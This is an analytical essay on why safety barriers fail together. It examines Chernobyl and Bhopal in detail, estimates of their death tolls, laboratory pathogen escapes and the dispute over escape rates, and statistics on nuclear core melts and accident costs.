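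The International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually called INSAG-7, gives the fullest account of the next attempt. In it, the agency's safety advisers revised their 1986 report and reprinted two Soviet inquiries. Operators began lowering the power shortly after 1 a.m. on 25 April 1986. At 2 p.m. the controller of the Kiev electricity grid asked them to postpone the test, so the reactor ran at about half power until 11.10 p.m. The delay left the test to the night shift. At 12.28 a.m., as the staff switched from one automatic control system to another, the power collapsed to 30 megawatts, about 1 per cent of full power, for reasons investigators never established.

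After a fall in power, a reactor accumulates xenon-135, a by-product of fission that absorbs neutrons. To raise the power again, the operators had to pull out more and more control rods. By 1.03 a.m. they had reached 200 megawatts but could not reach the 700 that the test plan required. They changed the plan on the spot and carried on, which the IAEA's advisers considered the worst thing they did. At such low power the instruments gave little information about the core. An operator had to rely mainly on experience and intuition, and might make up to 1,000 adjustments an hour.

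### A shutdown button that raised the power

The test began at 1:23:04. The turbine slowed, and four of the eight cooling pumps slowed with it. Thirty-six seconds later an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, for reasons that remain uncertain. Within three seconds, alarms indicated that the power was rising too fast. Six seconds after that, instruments registered a pressure rise that meant fuel channels had burst, and steam explosions destroyed the reactor.

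The button should have stopped the chain reaction by driving all the rods into the core. But each rod had a length of graphite below the part that absorbed neutrons. When an operator pulled the rod all the way out, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. As the rod started down, the graphite pushed that water out of the bottom of the channel. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction in the lower part of the core sped up before the absorbing section arrived. The rods also took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

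This hardly mattered as long as plenty of rods were already partly inserted. The rules required the equivalent of at least 15, but according to a calculation made after the accident, there were 8. The operators probably didn't know this, because the computer that calculated the figure was 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes. They had also learned to treat the minimum as a way of keeping the power even across the core. Nobody had told them that with too few rods inserted, the emergency shutdown could make things worse. The operators at Three Mile Island had likewise lacked a direct reading of the amount of water in the core, the quantity that mattered most.

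The designers knew about the fault. Engineers had found it in late 1983 during the start-up of an RBMK at Ignalina in Lithuania, and again during the start-up of Chernobyl's unit 4. The chief design engineer told the other plants that he would limit how many rods operators could fully withdraw, but the limit never came into force. An accident at an RBMK near Leningrad in 1975 had already shown that this type of reactor could become unstable. Officials blamed a badly made fuel channel, and the staff at Chernobyl never learned the real cause.

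The IAEA's advisers thought that pressing the button was probably the decisive step. The slowing pumps had also allowed more steam to form, and several other weaknesses could have set off an almost identical accident. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test and went to prison for it, disputed parts of the revised account. He argued in Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, that the advisers were wrong to think the high flow of coolant had made the water boil at the bottom of the core. The evidence that the rods were faulty doesn't depend on that point.

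### Blaming the operators

In August 1986 the Soviet scientist Valery Legasov presented his government's explanation of the Chernobyl accident in Vienna. He admitted that the reactor had weaknesses but blamed its operators for flagrantly breaking the rules, according to a history in Nuclear Engineering International. The IAEA's advisers accepted this explanation, but by 1992 they had withdrawn much of it.

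| Accusation in 1986 | Finding in 1992 |
|---|---|
| The operators ran the reactor below 700 megawatts, which the rules forbade | No such rule existed, though there should have been one |
| They disconnected the emergency cooling system | The chief engineer had approved this, and it did not affect the accident |
| They blocked an automatic shutdown linked to the turbines | Procedures required this at low power, and the shutdown might have destroyed the reactor sooner |
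| They disabled the protection against low water in the steam drums | They left one setting wrong, but a second level of protection still worked |
| They withdrew too many control rods | True, but they did not know the main danger of doing so |

According to the revised findings, disconnecting safety systems made little or no difference to the Chernobyl accident, although popular accounts often say the reactor exploded because reckless operators had switched them off. The system that failed was connected, and it raised the reactor's power. The advisers still thought the operators had behaved badly, especially in continuing a test under conditions that nobody had analysed. They also found poor attitudes to safety among the designers, the plant's managers and the regulators, and noted that the Soviet nuclear industry had not acted on the lessons of Three Mile Island.

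One of the Soviet inquiries quoted a document that called an accident like Chernobyl "inevitable". That judgement applied to RBMK reactors as they were in April 1986, with faulty control rods, slow shutdown and unsuitable instructions. Less than six weeks after the accident, the authorities announced that they would keep more rods in the core and add fixed absorbers. They later installed a shutdown system that worked in 2.5 seconds. RBMK reactors then ran for decades without another such explosion, so the judgement does not apply to RBMKs in general or to nuclear power as a whole.

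Chernobyl had no full containment building like the one at Three Mile Island. The chamber around its core could withstand the steam from two burst fuel channels. When more burst, the pressure lifted the 2,000-tonne cover and tore the remaining channels apart. The Soviet inquiry found too little research to say whether a containment building would have reduced the consequences much. The one at Three Mile Island withstood a hydrogen explosion, but that was in a different kind of reactor, and Chernobyl's explosions were far more violent.

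### The release and the late evacuation

Radioactive material escaped from Chernobyl for about ten days. The main measurements are in *Sources and Effects of Ionizing Radiation* (2011), by the UN's scientific committee on radiation (UNSCEAR). Soviet authorities classed 150,000 square kilometres, home to more than 5 million people, as contaminated, and another 45,000 square kilometres elsewhere in Europe passed the same contamination threshold. Even so, atmospheric nuclear weapons tests had released about eleven times as much caesium-137, the most important long-lived substance in the fallout, as the accident did.

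The town of Pripyat, three kilometres from the reactor, had nearly 50,000 inhabitants. Buses began evacuating them about 36 hours after the explosion. The Soviet government made no public announcement until the evening of 28 April, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. The authorities evacuated 115,000 people by the end of 1986 and later resettled another 220,000. A speech for the fortieth anniversary, in the United Nations' *On Chernobyl Disaster Day, UN Secretary-General calls for remembering the past*, put the total at about 350,000.

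A prompt ban on fresh milk would have prevented much of the lasting harm to health from Chernobyl. Cows ate grass contaminated with iodine-131, children drank the milk, and the iodine collected in their thyroid glands. Iodine-131 has a half-life of eight days, so the danger was greatest in the first weeks. Poland quickly gave people ordinary iodine, which keeps the radioactive kind out of the thyroid, and several countries withdrew fresh milk from sale. UNSCEAR found that such measures generally made thyroid doses negligible, while Soviet farmers, particularly private ones, did not get timely advice.

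### How many people Chernobyl killed

Two workers at Chernobyl died of injuries immediately or soon after the accident. Another 134 plant staff and emergency workers developed acute radiation sickness, and 28 of them died within four months. Doctors know each of these people by name, and the causes of death are essentially undisputed.

Thyroid cancer is the next clearest effect. A French government review, ASNR (2026), still highlights it in people exposed as children or adolescents. Doctors registered about 20,000 cases between 1991 and 2015 among people who were under 18 in 1986 and lived in the affected parts of the former Soviet Union, according to UN News' *One in four thyroid cancer cases registered near Chernobyl site*. UNSCEAR attributes about a quarter of them, some 5,000, to radiation. The disease is usually treatable, and 15 patients had died of it by 2005.

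Analysts calculate all the larger death tolls by adding up everyone's radiation dose and multiplying the total by an estimated risk of fatal cancer. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Chernobyl* gives this risk as 5 per cent per sievert, the unit of dose. The method assumes that risk stays proportional to dose, even at very small doses. The table applies the 5 per cent figure to UNSCEAR's figures for doses up to 2005, and each row includes the people in the row above.

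| People included | Number | Total dose (person-sieverts) | Calculated cancer deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-up workers and evacuees | 645,000 | 64,800 | 3,200 |
| Also residents of contaminated areas | 7 million | 123,700 | 6,200 |
| Also the rest of Belarus, Ukraine and the affected Russian regions, and most of Europe | 600 million | 319,800 | 16,000 |

The toll rises fivefold only because the calculation includes more people, with no disagreement about the medicine. The two best-known official figures differ for a similar reason. Nuclear Engineering International's *consequences for health* explains that the figure of about 4,000 deaths covers about 590,000 of the most exposed people. It includes 47 emergency workers, apparently the 28 who died of radiation sickness and 19 who survived it but died later, mostly of causes that UNSCEAR does not attribute to radiation. The World Health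 Organization's figure of up to 9,000, reported in UN News's *UN issues landmark health report on Chernobyl*, adds several million people from less contaminated districts.

Nobody can check these totals by counting deaths. The Chernobyl Forum (2005), a group of UN agencies and the three worst-affected countries, expected perhaps 100,000 people in the most exposed groups to die of cancer from other causes, and several thousand more because of the accident. Changes in smoking or medical care could hide those extra deaths. In the rest of Europe, the average extra dose over twenty years was 0.3 millisieverts, about as much as a person receives from natural sources in six or seven weeks. Under the standard risk factor, that dose adds about a one in 67,000 risk of fatal cancer per person. UNSCEAR declined to project deaths from doses this small because nobody knows whether they cause any cancer.

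Some critics think the official bodies have been too reassuring. Baverstock and Williams argued that the focus on thyroid cancer had diverted attention from other possible effects. That is a reasonable complaint about research, since a study too small to detect an effect can't rule one out. The highest claims are much harder to believe. The anti-nuclear group Laka (2011) cites a calculation of up to 900,000 casualties. If that means deaths, the risk per unit of dose would have to be more than 50 times the standard estimate. A range of about 4,000 to 16,000 eventual deaths fits the usual assumptions, and the true number could be lower if very small doses are harmless.

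The Chernobyl accident also harmed people through fear, displacement and lost livelihoods. The Chernobyl Forum found more depression, anxiety and unexplained physical symptoms in the affected population than in comparison groups. The Forum could not separate the effect of the accident from that of the Soviet collapse a few years later.

### The plant at Bhopal

Union Carbide, an American chemical company, owned just over half of the Indian firm that ran the Bhopal plant, and the Indian government held 22 per cent. The plant made the pesticide Sevin. *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath* (Broughton, 2005) describes how the plant became more dangerous. At first it mixed chemicals imported in small quantities. Under pressure from competitors, the company then began making the ingredients on the site, although the city had zoned the land for light industry and commerce.

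One ingredient was methyl isocyanate, a volatile and very poisonous liquid that gives off heat when it reacts with water. According to *The export of hazardous industries in 2015*, large German and Japanese chemical companies would not store it in big tanks. The Bhopal plant had about 40 tonnes in a single tank, and thousands of poor families lived in huts beside the plant.

By 1984 Indian farmers were short of money and the Bhopal plant was running at a quarter of its capacity. In July its managers were told to close it and prepare it for sale. When they found no buyer, they planned to move parts of it to another country, but kept it running in the meantime. The company had cut staff, pay, training and maintenance. A sister plant in West Virginia had much better safety equipment and procedures.

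Inspectors from the American parent company listed serious safety problems at the Bhopal plant in 1982, and a local journalist, Rajkumar Keswani, published warnings before the disaster that the plant could destroy the city. The local government also knew of problems but hesitated to burden a struggling employer with expensive rules.

On the evening of 2 December 1984 about a tonne of water got into the tank. At 11 p.m. an operator noticed a small leak and rising pressure. Several devices should have prevented or limited a release:

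- **Refrigeration.** A cooling unit should have kept the liquid cold, which would have slowed any reaction. Workers had drained its coolant for use elsewhere in the plant.
- **The scrubber.** This device neutralised escaping gas with caustic soda. It had been off for three weeks.
- **The flare.** This tower burned off gas, and it had been out of action for three months.

Repairing the scrubber and flare might not have been enough. Engineers had sized both for modest leaks, and neither could have handled a whole tank of methyl isocyanate reacting at once. The plant's water sprays did not reach the height where the gas was escaping. Keeping the tank cold or storing far less of the chemical would have been better protection, because either would have taken effect before a large cloud formed.

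At about 1 a.m. the safety valve opened. Roughly 40 tonnes of gas escaped over 90 minutes, according to *Bhopal, Dunsmuir and TRPA1*, and spread along the ground as a fog heavier than air. Most residents were asleep and had little or no warning. The city had no plan for mass casualties, and its four main hospitals had too few doctors and beds.

Doctors did not know what gas their patients had breathed. Methyl isocyanate can release hydrogen cyanide when it reaches 200°C, and Broughton reports clear evidence that the tank got that hot. Some of the dead had the cherry-red blood typical of cyanide poisoning, and many patients improved after treatment with sodium thiosulphate, a cyanide antidote. Union Carbide first recommended the drug, then withdrew its advice and denied that there had been any cyanide. Researchers continued to disagree about this. The company had never told the city's doctors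 how to treat victims of such a leak, so they had to work this out during the emergency.

### Sabotage or negligence

Investigators agree that water started the reaction. They disagree about how it got into the tank.

Union Carbide says that a disgruntled worker deliberately connected a water hose to the tank. Most of the evidence comes from an inquiry the company commissioned from the consultancy Arthur D. Little. Its investigator, Ashok Kalelkar, reported in 1988 that a pressure gauge was missing from the tank on the morning after the leak and that a witness had seen a hose nearby. He argued that someone had altered the plant's logs. He also reported that a pipe that cleaning water would have had to pass through to reach the tank was dry when workers drilled into it two months after the leak.

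The rival explanation is that water from routine cleaning leaked into the tank. Workers had been flushing pipes that evening without inserting a metal disc to seal off the section they were washing. Water could then have passed through faulty valves and connecting pipes. Broughton accepts this version. He says the company had also blamed a previously unknown group of Sikh extremists, and that many independent sources discredited its sabotage theories.

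Kalelkar's physical observations, especially the dry pipe, deserve an answer. But he was working for Union Carbide, which stood to gain from his conclusion, and much of his case rested on interviews held long after the event. The company has never brought the supposed saboteur to court. The civil case ended in a settlement, so no trial tested the competing explanations. In 2010 an Indian court convicted seven former executives and managers of the Indian firm of causing death by negligence.

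The dispute over whether a worker attached a hose matters less for the toll than either side's lawyers might suggest. If one did, the first event was misuse rather than an accident or an error, but the saboteur did not drain the refrigeration unit, switch off the scrubber or put 40 tonnes of poison beside a slum. A plant where one angry employee with a hose can cause mass deaths is also badly protected against mistakes.

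### How many people Bhopal killed

Among later scientific papers, *Neurocognitive function in women affected by the Bhopal gas disaster* puts the total dead at Bhopal at 2,500 to 5,000, and *Changes in Risk in Medium Business Plating and Paint Manufacturing Plants* gives 2,500 to 6,000. Broughton puts the immediate deaths at about 3,800, but notes estimates as high as 10,000 for the first few days and reports of another 15,000 to 20,000 premature deaths over the next two decades. The highest total is therefore more than ten times the lowest.

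Part of the gap comes from counting deaths over different periods. Even the toll for the first days is uncertain, because families and officials buried or cremated many bodies quickly and without records. Later deaths are harder to attribute to the gas, because lung disease was already common among poor people in Bhopal. Researchers would have had to compare people who breathed the gas with similar people who did not, but *A comparative assessment of major international disasters* reports that nobody assessed exposure at the time and that there was no organised long-term monitoring. Many residents fled when the plant restarted to use up its remaining methyl isocyanate, and never came back. Estimates of the number who breathed the gas range from 200,000 to more than 500,000.

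Compensation also affected the casualty figures. Union Carbide settled for $470 million in 1989, on the disputed assumption that 3,000 people had died and 102,000 had permanent disabilities. By October 2003 officials had awarded compensation to 554,895 people for injuries and to 15,310 survivors of people who had died, with the families of the dead receiving $2,200 on average. If each of those survivors represents one death, the government had accepted about five times as many deaths as the settlement assumed. Such awards depend on administrative rules and do not prove what killed each person, but they make the lowest estimates hard to defend as a complete toll.

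### The two disasters compared

| | Chernobyl | Bhopal |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Radioactive material in a reactor core | 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate in one tank |
| Control of the reaction | Too few rods inserted, and steam increased the power | Refrigeration unit drained of coolant |
| Emergency equipment | Shutdown rods were slow and at first raised the power | Scrubber and flare out of service and too small |
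| Physical barrier | Cover lifted when more than two fuel channels burst | Safety valve opened to the air |
| Protection of the public | Evacuation after 36 hours, milk advice late | Little warning, no emergency plan, homes beside the plant |
| Who had known of weaknesses | Reactor designers and senior scientists | Company inspectors, managers and local officials |
| Area | 150,000 km² in the Soviet Union, 45,000 km² elsewhere | Much of one city |
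| Duration of release | About 10 days | About 90 minutes |
| Early deaths | 30 | 2,500 to 10,000 |
| Later deaths | 15 from thyroid cancer by 2005; total projected from dose about 4,000 to 16,000 | Reports of 15,000 to 20,000 over two decades |
| Displacement | 335,000 to 350,000 people | Many fled, with no reliable count |
| Compensation | State benefits for several million people | $470 million settlement |
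| Convictions | The plant's director and five other staff in 1987 | Seven former executives and managers in 2010 |
| New rules | RBMK modifications, and treaties on early warning and assistance | Indian environmental and chemical safety laws, and process safety standards abroad |

*Establishing the National Institute for Research in Environmental Health, India* lists India's Environment Protection Act of 1986, changes to its factory law in 1987, rules on planning for chemical accidents in 1996 and a disaster management law in 2005. Broughton thought economic growth often took precedence over enforcing such laws.

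### Why the barriers failed together

Each site had several layers of protection, but they were not independent. At Chernobyl the same rods adjusted the power, kept it even across the core and shut the reactor down in an emergency. When the operators withdrew rods to raise the power, they also weakened the emergency shutdown and increased the tendency of steam to speed up the reaction. At Bhopal the layers failed for a common reason. The plant was losing money and about to close, so its managers had little reason to spend on refrigeration, repairs or staff. Multiplying the separate chances of each layer failing would have badly underestimated the risk at both sites.

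The two cases can't show how often barriers fail together. People study them because they ended in disaster, and hardly anyone writes about a plant where the scrubber was broken but no water got into the tank. About fifteen RBMK reactors with similar control rods were running in April 1986, and one exploded. Nobody has even that rough a count for chemical plants with idle safety equipment and crowded neighbourhoods nearby.

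Perrow was right that both disasters were avoidable. Engineers had proposed longer absorbing sections for Chernobyl's control rods, and Bhopal's managers could have left the refrigeration on or stored less poison. A pessimist can fairly reply that the people with the power to act on the warnings failed to do so. The Soviet designers kept assuring everyone that the reactor was safe, and officials in Bhopal feared losing an employer. Discovering a defect did not prevent the disaster at either site, so anyone who expects organisations to learn from near misses has to explain why they would do better next time.

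Each disaster began at a single site with a known operator. Very few organisations could build an RBMK or make methyl isocyanate by the tonne, so the spread of both technologies was still contained. Physical containment failed at both sites, and control of the running reactor also failed at Chernobyl. Concentrated ownership did not prevent either disaster, but it made the response to Chernobyl much easier. One government owned every RBMK and could order the same changes at all of them within weeks. If millions of people had owned such reactors, each owner would have had to learn of the fault and agree to fix it.

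## How often laboratories, reactors and aircraft fail

The rate at which barriers fail is the number of failures divided by the exposure, meaning the number of laboratory-years, reactor-years or flights in which a failure could have happened. Researchers have tried to calculate this rate for biological laboratories, nuclear reactors and airliners, with very different degrees of success. Airline crashes are hard to hide, but laboratory infections can go uncounted because a worker who catches salmonella, for example, may never find out that it came from work.

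### Infections and escapes from laboratories

For *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023) searched journals, databases and news reports for laboratory-acquired infections, which people catch through laboratory work, and escapes, in which a pathogen gets past its containment because of a procedural or engineering failure. A release that stays inside the laboratory counts as an internal escape.

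Researchers found 309 laboratory infections and eight deaths. One common type of salmonella caused half of the infections, including 109 in a single outbreak among students and staff of teaching and clinical laboratories in 38 American states. Procedural errors, such as poor technique or the wrong protective equipment, caused 69 per cent of all infections. Pathogens also escaped 16 times, reaching the outside environment in 12 cases.

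Most of the escapes made few people ill or none. The largest exception was in 2019, when a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, used expired disinfectant and released *Brucella* bacteria. The leak infected 10,528 people, more than 99 per cent of the human cases that Blacksell and colleagues list for all 16 escapes. Brucellosis can be a long and miserable illness, but it rarely kills and hardly ever spreads between people.

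These counts are far too low. The review has three infections in Canada for the whole period, but *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) describes nine incidents in six years. The review has 28 infections for all of Europe, while a survey in Belgium alone found 94 between 2007 and 2012, according to *A Review of Laboratory-Acquired Infections in the Asia-Pacific*. More than three quarters of the infections in the review occurred in the United States, probably more because of how accidents are reported there than because American laboratories are careless. Few countries require anyone to report laboratory accidents (Chatham House, *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches*). *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025), a later review by some of the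 same researchers, covered three more years and found 712 infections. Three more years can't plausibly explain so large a rise, so much of it probably comes from a different literature search.

Under-reporting also distorts the estimated fatality rate, because people are more likely to write up an infection that kills. The true share of fatal infections is probably below the 2.6 per cent in the 2023 review.

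In their review, Blacksell and colleagues could not calculate a rate because they did not know how many laboratories or workers there were, and better reporting of accidents would not fill that gap. They thought that infections had probably become rarer since 1951, when American researchers surveyed about 5,000 laboratories and found 1,342 infections and 39 deaths. But they wrote that, because reporting was not mandatory, their own figures might be only a small part of the total.

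### Four cases

In 1977, an H1N1 influenza virus appeared in China and the Soviet Union and spread around the world. It mostly infected people under about 26, because older people had already been exposed to related strains. The virus was genetically almost identical to strains from around 1950. Influenza viruses normally change every year, so somebody had most likely kept this one in a freezer. Klotz and Sylvester (2014), in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, list the pandemic among outbreaks that began in laboratories. The Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier disagrees. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), he points out that researchers at the time tested both weakened and ordinary strains on people, and that nobody knows what happened. If a vaccine trial released the virus, tighter seals on laboratories would not have prevented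 the pandemic, because the researchers would have infected people on purpose.

In 1978, Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, caught smallpox while working one floor above a smallpox laboratory. She died that September, the last person known to have died of the disease. Her mother also caught it but survived. Official investigators thought the virus had travelled through an air duct, but a court acquitted the university, and the route remains uncertain. Governments later agreed to keep the virus at only two sites, one American and one Russian. But in 2014, staff moving a laboratory at the US National Institutes of Health found forgotten vials of it in cold storage.

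In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Workers had reportedly removed a clogged filter, and the next shift started up without it. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the military cause only in 1992. Accident statistics compiled from official statements in the 1980s would therefore have omitted one of the deadliest pathogen escapes on record.

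The coronavirus that causes severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) escaped from laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing in 2003 and 2004, within nine months of the end of the natural epidemic.

| Place | Date | People exposed | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | August 2003 | 84 | 1 |
| Taiwan | December 2003 | 74 | 1 |
| Beijing | April 2004 | 747 | 11 |

Blacksell and colleagues attribute all three to procedural errors. The Taiwanese laboratory worked at biosafety level 4, the highest level, according to *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*. In Beijing the infection spread to other people and killed the mother of an infected student before health officials stopped it.

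Scientists still dispute whether the COVID-19 pandemic began with a laboratory accident or with infected animals.

The harm in the four cases had little to do with how badly containment failed. Anthrax does not spread between people, so the outbreak at Sverdlovsk was limited to those who had breathed the spores. SARS patients are most infectious once they are visibly ill, which gave officials time to trace contacts. Doctors in Birmingham had a smallpox vaccine. Influenza spreads before people feel sick, and in 1977 nobody was looking for it. The rate of escapes is therefore a poor guide to pandemic risk unless pathogens that can spread widely are counted separately.

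### The dispute over the escape rate

Klotz and Sylvester produced the best-known estimate of how often pathogens escape from laboratories. American laboratories must report accidents involving certain especially dangerous pathogens and toxins. Between 2004 and 2010, four workers at biosafety level 3 caught infections that nobody detected or reported at the time. Klotz and Sylvester counted each infection as an escape because the infected worker went home. An average of 292 laboratories over seven years makes 2,044 laboratory-years, so four escapes give a rate of about 0.2 per cent per laboratory per year. They considered this an underestimate because the 2,044 also includes laboratories at levels 2 and 4.

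They then applied the repeated-risk formula to research that makes dangerous influenza viruses more contagious. Ten laboratories working for ten years would have an 18 per cent chance of at least one escape. Their worst case used a much higher rate of 2.4 per cent a year, taken from a government assessment of a planned animal-disease laboratory in Kansas, which raised the chance to 91 per cent. In that case, if an escape had a 30 per cent chance of starting a pandemic, the programme would have a 27 per cent chance of causing one.

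The Kansas assessment is a poor basis for any estimate. Its first estimate of the chance of a release was about 70 per cent over 50 years, which the government later lowered to 0.11 per cent. A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, said that the lower figure relied on unsupported and overly optimistic rates of human error.

Fouchier, whose laboratory in Rotterdam did the research, objected to the 0.2 per cent, saying that none of the infections in the American data involved a virus and that his laboratory was much safer than an ordinary one at level 3. His staff handled the viruses inside airtight cabinets, worked in pairs with animals and had been vaccinated. He assumed that the equipment and training cut the risk at least tenfold, then multiplied by 0.35 for the vaccine and 0.2 for prompt treatment with an antiviral drug. This brought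 the expected rate to less than one infection in a million years. After also allowing for quarantine and assuming that the virus would spread poorly, he expected an infection to pass to somebody else less than once in 33 billion years.

The first objection is correct but weaker than it looks. A record of no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years rules out only rates above about 0.15 per cent a year. This limit comes from dividing 3 by the length of the record, the same rule that applies to nuclear deterrence. The real limit is higher, because many of those laboratories did not work with viruses. SARS viruses have escaped at least five times in about twenty years, according to Undark's *The Challenges of Calculating a Lab Leak Risk*.

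Fouchier's multiplication treats the safeguards as independent, but they can fail together, as engineers found with backup pumps. The drug and the quarantine both depend on a worker noticing the exposure and admitting it. Nobody had detected or reported the American infections that started the argument. Klotz added in *Human error in high-biocontainment labs* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2019) that Fouchier had mostly discussed mechanical systems, while human error hardly depends on the pathogen or the biosafety level. The last claim may be too strong, since an airtight cabinet makes at least some mistakes harmless.

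Fouchier has stronger evidence about what happens after an infection, but it hardly helps in estimating how often a contagious influenza virus would spread beyond the first victim. According to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, American laboratories filed 639 reports of possible releases in the same seven years. Of these, 11 involved infections, and none of the 11 workers infected anybody else. However, ten of them had brucellosis or tularaemia and the other had a fungal disease, and such diseases hardly ever pass between people.

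### Fifty laboratories over twenty years

Suppose that 50 laboratories work with a dangerous pathogen for 20 years, or 1,000 laboratory-years in total. If each laboratory has a 0.2 per cent chance of an escape each year, the chance that none of them has one is 0.998^1,000, or about 14 per cent. The chance of at least one escape is therefore about 86 per cent.

The table repeats the calculation for a rate ten times lower and for Fouchier's rate. The last column uses a 2016 estimate, made by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific for the American government, that one escape in 250 starts a pandemic.

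| Yearly chance of escape per laboratory | Expected number of escapes | Chance of at least one escape | Chance of a pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2 | 86% | 0.8% |
| 0.02% | 0.2 | 18% | 0.08% |
| 0.0001% | 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.0004% |

Making every laboratory ten times safer cuts the chance of at least one escape by less than a factor of five, because two escapes are expected at the higher rate and only one is needed to count. It still cuts the chance of a pandemic by a factor of almost exactly ten. People who argue that "at least one" accident is nearly certain are often using a measure that understates the benefit of safety. If the number of laboratories also grows tenfold, to 500, the figures in the second row return to those in the first.

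The 0.2 per cent rate is uncertain because it is based on four infections. Its 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.5 per cent, which puts the chance of an escape from the 50 laboratories between 41 and 99 per cent.

Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, argued that even the escape rate Fouchier calculated was unacceptably high. Thirty laboratories as safe as Fouchier's would together have a 0.03 per cent chance of an escape in ten years. Klotz assumed that one escape in ten would cause a pandemic and that a pandemic would kill 140 million people. The expected toll is therefore 4,200 deaths over the decade, or 14 per laboratory per year, and no ethics committee would approve an experiment with that expected toll. The argument is sound if one accepts the figure of 140 million, but Fouchier did not, because viruses that researchers have adapted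 to ferrets may spread poorly among humans.

Undark compares several estimates of how often a laboratory accident would lead to a pandemic, and they differ enormously. The epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Tom Inglesby thought that one laboratory working on such influenza viruses would cause a pandemic once in 1,000 to 10,000 years, which is at least three million times as often as Fouchier's figure. Gryphon expected an accidental infection from all American influenza and coronavirus laboratories together every three to 8.5 years, which implies a pandemic roughly every 750 to 2,100 years. Rocco Casagrande, who co-founded Gryphon and worked on its report, did not trust such absolute figures and thought that comparisons between types of research were more useful. Klotz replied that there is enough data for a specific estimate. Casagrande's argument is more convincing because nobody has a complete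 list of accidents for even one country, but a government deciding whether to fund the research still has to act on some estimate.

### Core melts per reactor-year

Accident rates are easier to calculate for nuclear reactors, because the number of reactors and their dates of operation are known. Rose and Sweeting (2018), in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, counted 14,766 reactor-years up to the end of 2011. In that time, four accidents melted part or all of a core in a power reactor: one near Dumfries in Scotland in 1967, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, and Fukushima in Japan in 2011, where an earthquake and tsunami led to three meltdowns on one site. That is one accident in about 3,700 reactor-years, with a 95 per cent interval from one in 1,442 to one in 13,548.

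Other writers get higher rates by drawing the boundaries differently.

| Count | Core accidents | Reactor-years | One accident per |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rose and Sweeting | 4 | 14,766 | 3,700 reactor-years |
| The same, with Fukushima as three | 6 | 14,766 | 2,500 |
| Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* | 10 | over 19,000 | 1,900 |
| *General Conclusions* | 11 | 14,400 | 1,300 |

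The broader counts include any damage to a reactor core. Rose and Sweeting left out military and experimental reactors, which is sensible for a study of power stations, and counted Fukushima as one accident because its three meltdowns had the same cause. Visualizing Energy considers the real risk significantly lower than the figure it gets by simple division.

Even the lowest of these rates is well above what engineers once predicted. A 1975 US government study traced the ways a core could melt and estimated one accident in 20,000 reactor-years, which is outside Rose and Sweeting's interval. Defenders of the method say that such studies often covered only normal operation and faults arising inside the plant. If so, they left out tsunamis. Fouchier's calculation has the same limitation, since it covered only the failures he had thought of.

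Rose and Sweeting expected the world's 443 reactors to have about three core melts in 25 years, though anything from 0.8 to 7.7 would fit the data. No power reactor is known to have had a core melt since Fukushima. At that rate, there was about a one in six chance of going this long without one, so the gap is a hopeful sign but doesn't prove that reactors have become safer.

Rose and Sweeting also studied smaller accidents, which are more numerous, to see whether the nuclear industry had learned from experience. The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps its members' reports public for only 12 months, so they used two unofficial lists. In the *Guardian* newspaper's list, the rate fell in the earliest years and then levelled off at about one accident per 1,000 reactor-years. In a longer list by the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool, it fell from 10 per 1,000 reactor-years in 1963 to 4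 in 2010. Sovacool's list also includes 54 accidents in the United States, compared with about 15 expected from the rate in other countries. American reactors may have been less safe, or their accidents may have been easier to find out about.

### A few accidents cause most of the harm

*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) measures nuclear accidents by their cost in dollars, because a simple count would give a leaking pipe the same weight as Chernobyl. The cost includes destroyed property, clean-up, evacuation, lost output, legal claims and $6 million for each death. The paper covers accidents at mines, fuel factories and waste stores as well as reactors.

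The rate of nuclear accidents costing at least $20 million fell from the 1970s and dropped markedly after Chernobyl. Since then it has stayed at about 0.002 to 0.003 accidents per operating reactor per year, or roughly one a year worldwide. The median cost of these accidents also fell, from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards.

The largest accidents did not shrink in the same way. After 1980 the costs follow what statisticians call a heavy-tailed distribution. The chance that an accident costs more than some amount x falls in proportion to

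x^(−0.55)

so an accident ten times as expensive is only about three and a half times as rare. Human height is very different: people twice the average height don't exist, let alone people ten times as tall. In an enlarged set of 216 events, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2016), in *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*, found that Chernobyl and Fukushima together made up 84 per cent of all the damage, and the ten costliest events 94 per cent.

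Average losses are a poor guide to the risk of nuclear accidents because they depend heavily on the worst accident assumed possible. In the 2015 model, the expected cost is about $1.5 billion a year if nothing worse than Fukushima can happen, and $5.5 billion if an accident ten times as costly is possible. The record so far would look the same in either case. With no upper limit on the cost of an accident, the average is infinite. Most years cost far less than any of these averages, so a long run of ordinary years may wrongly persuade people that the risk is small.

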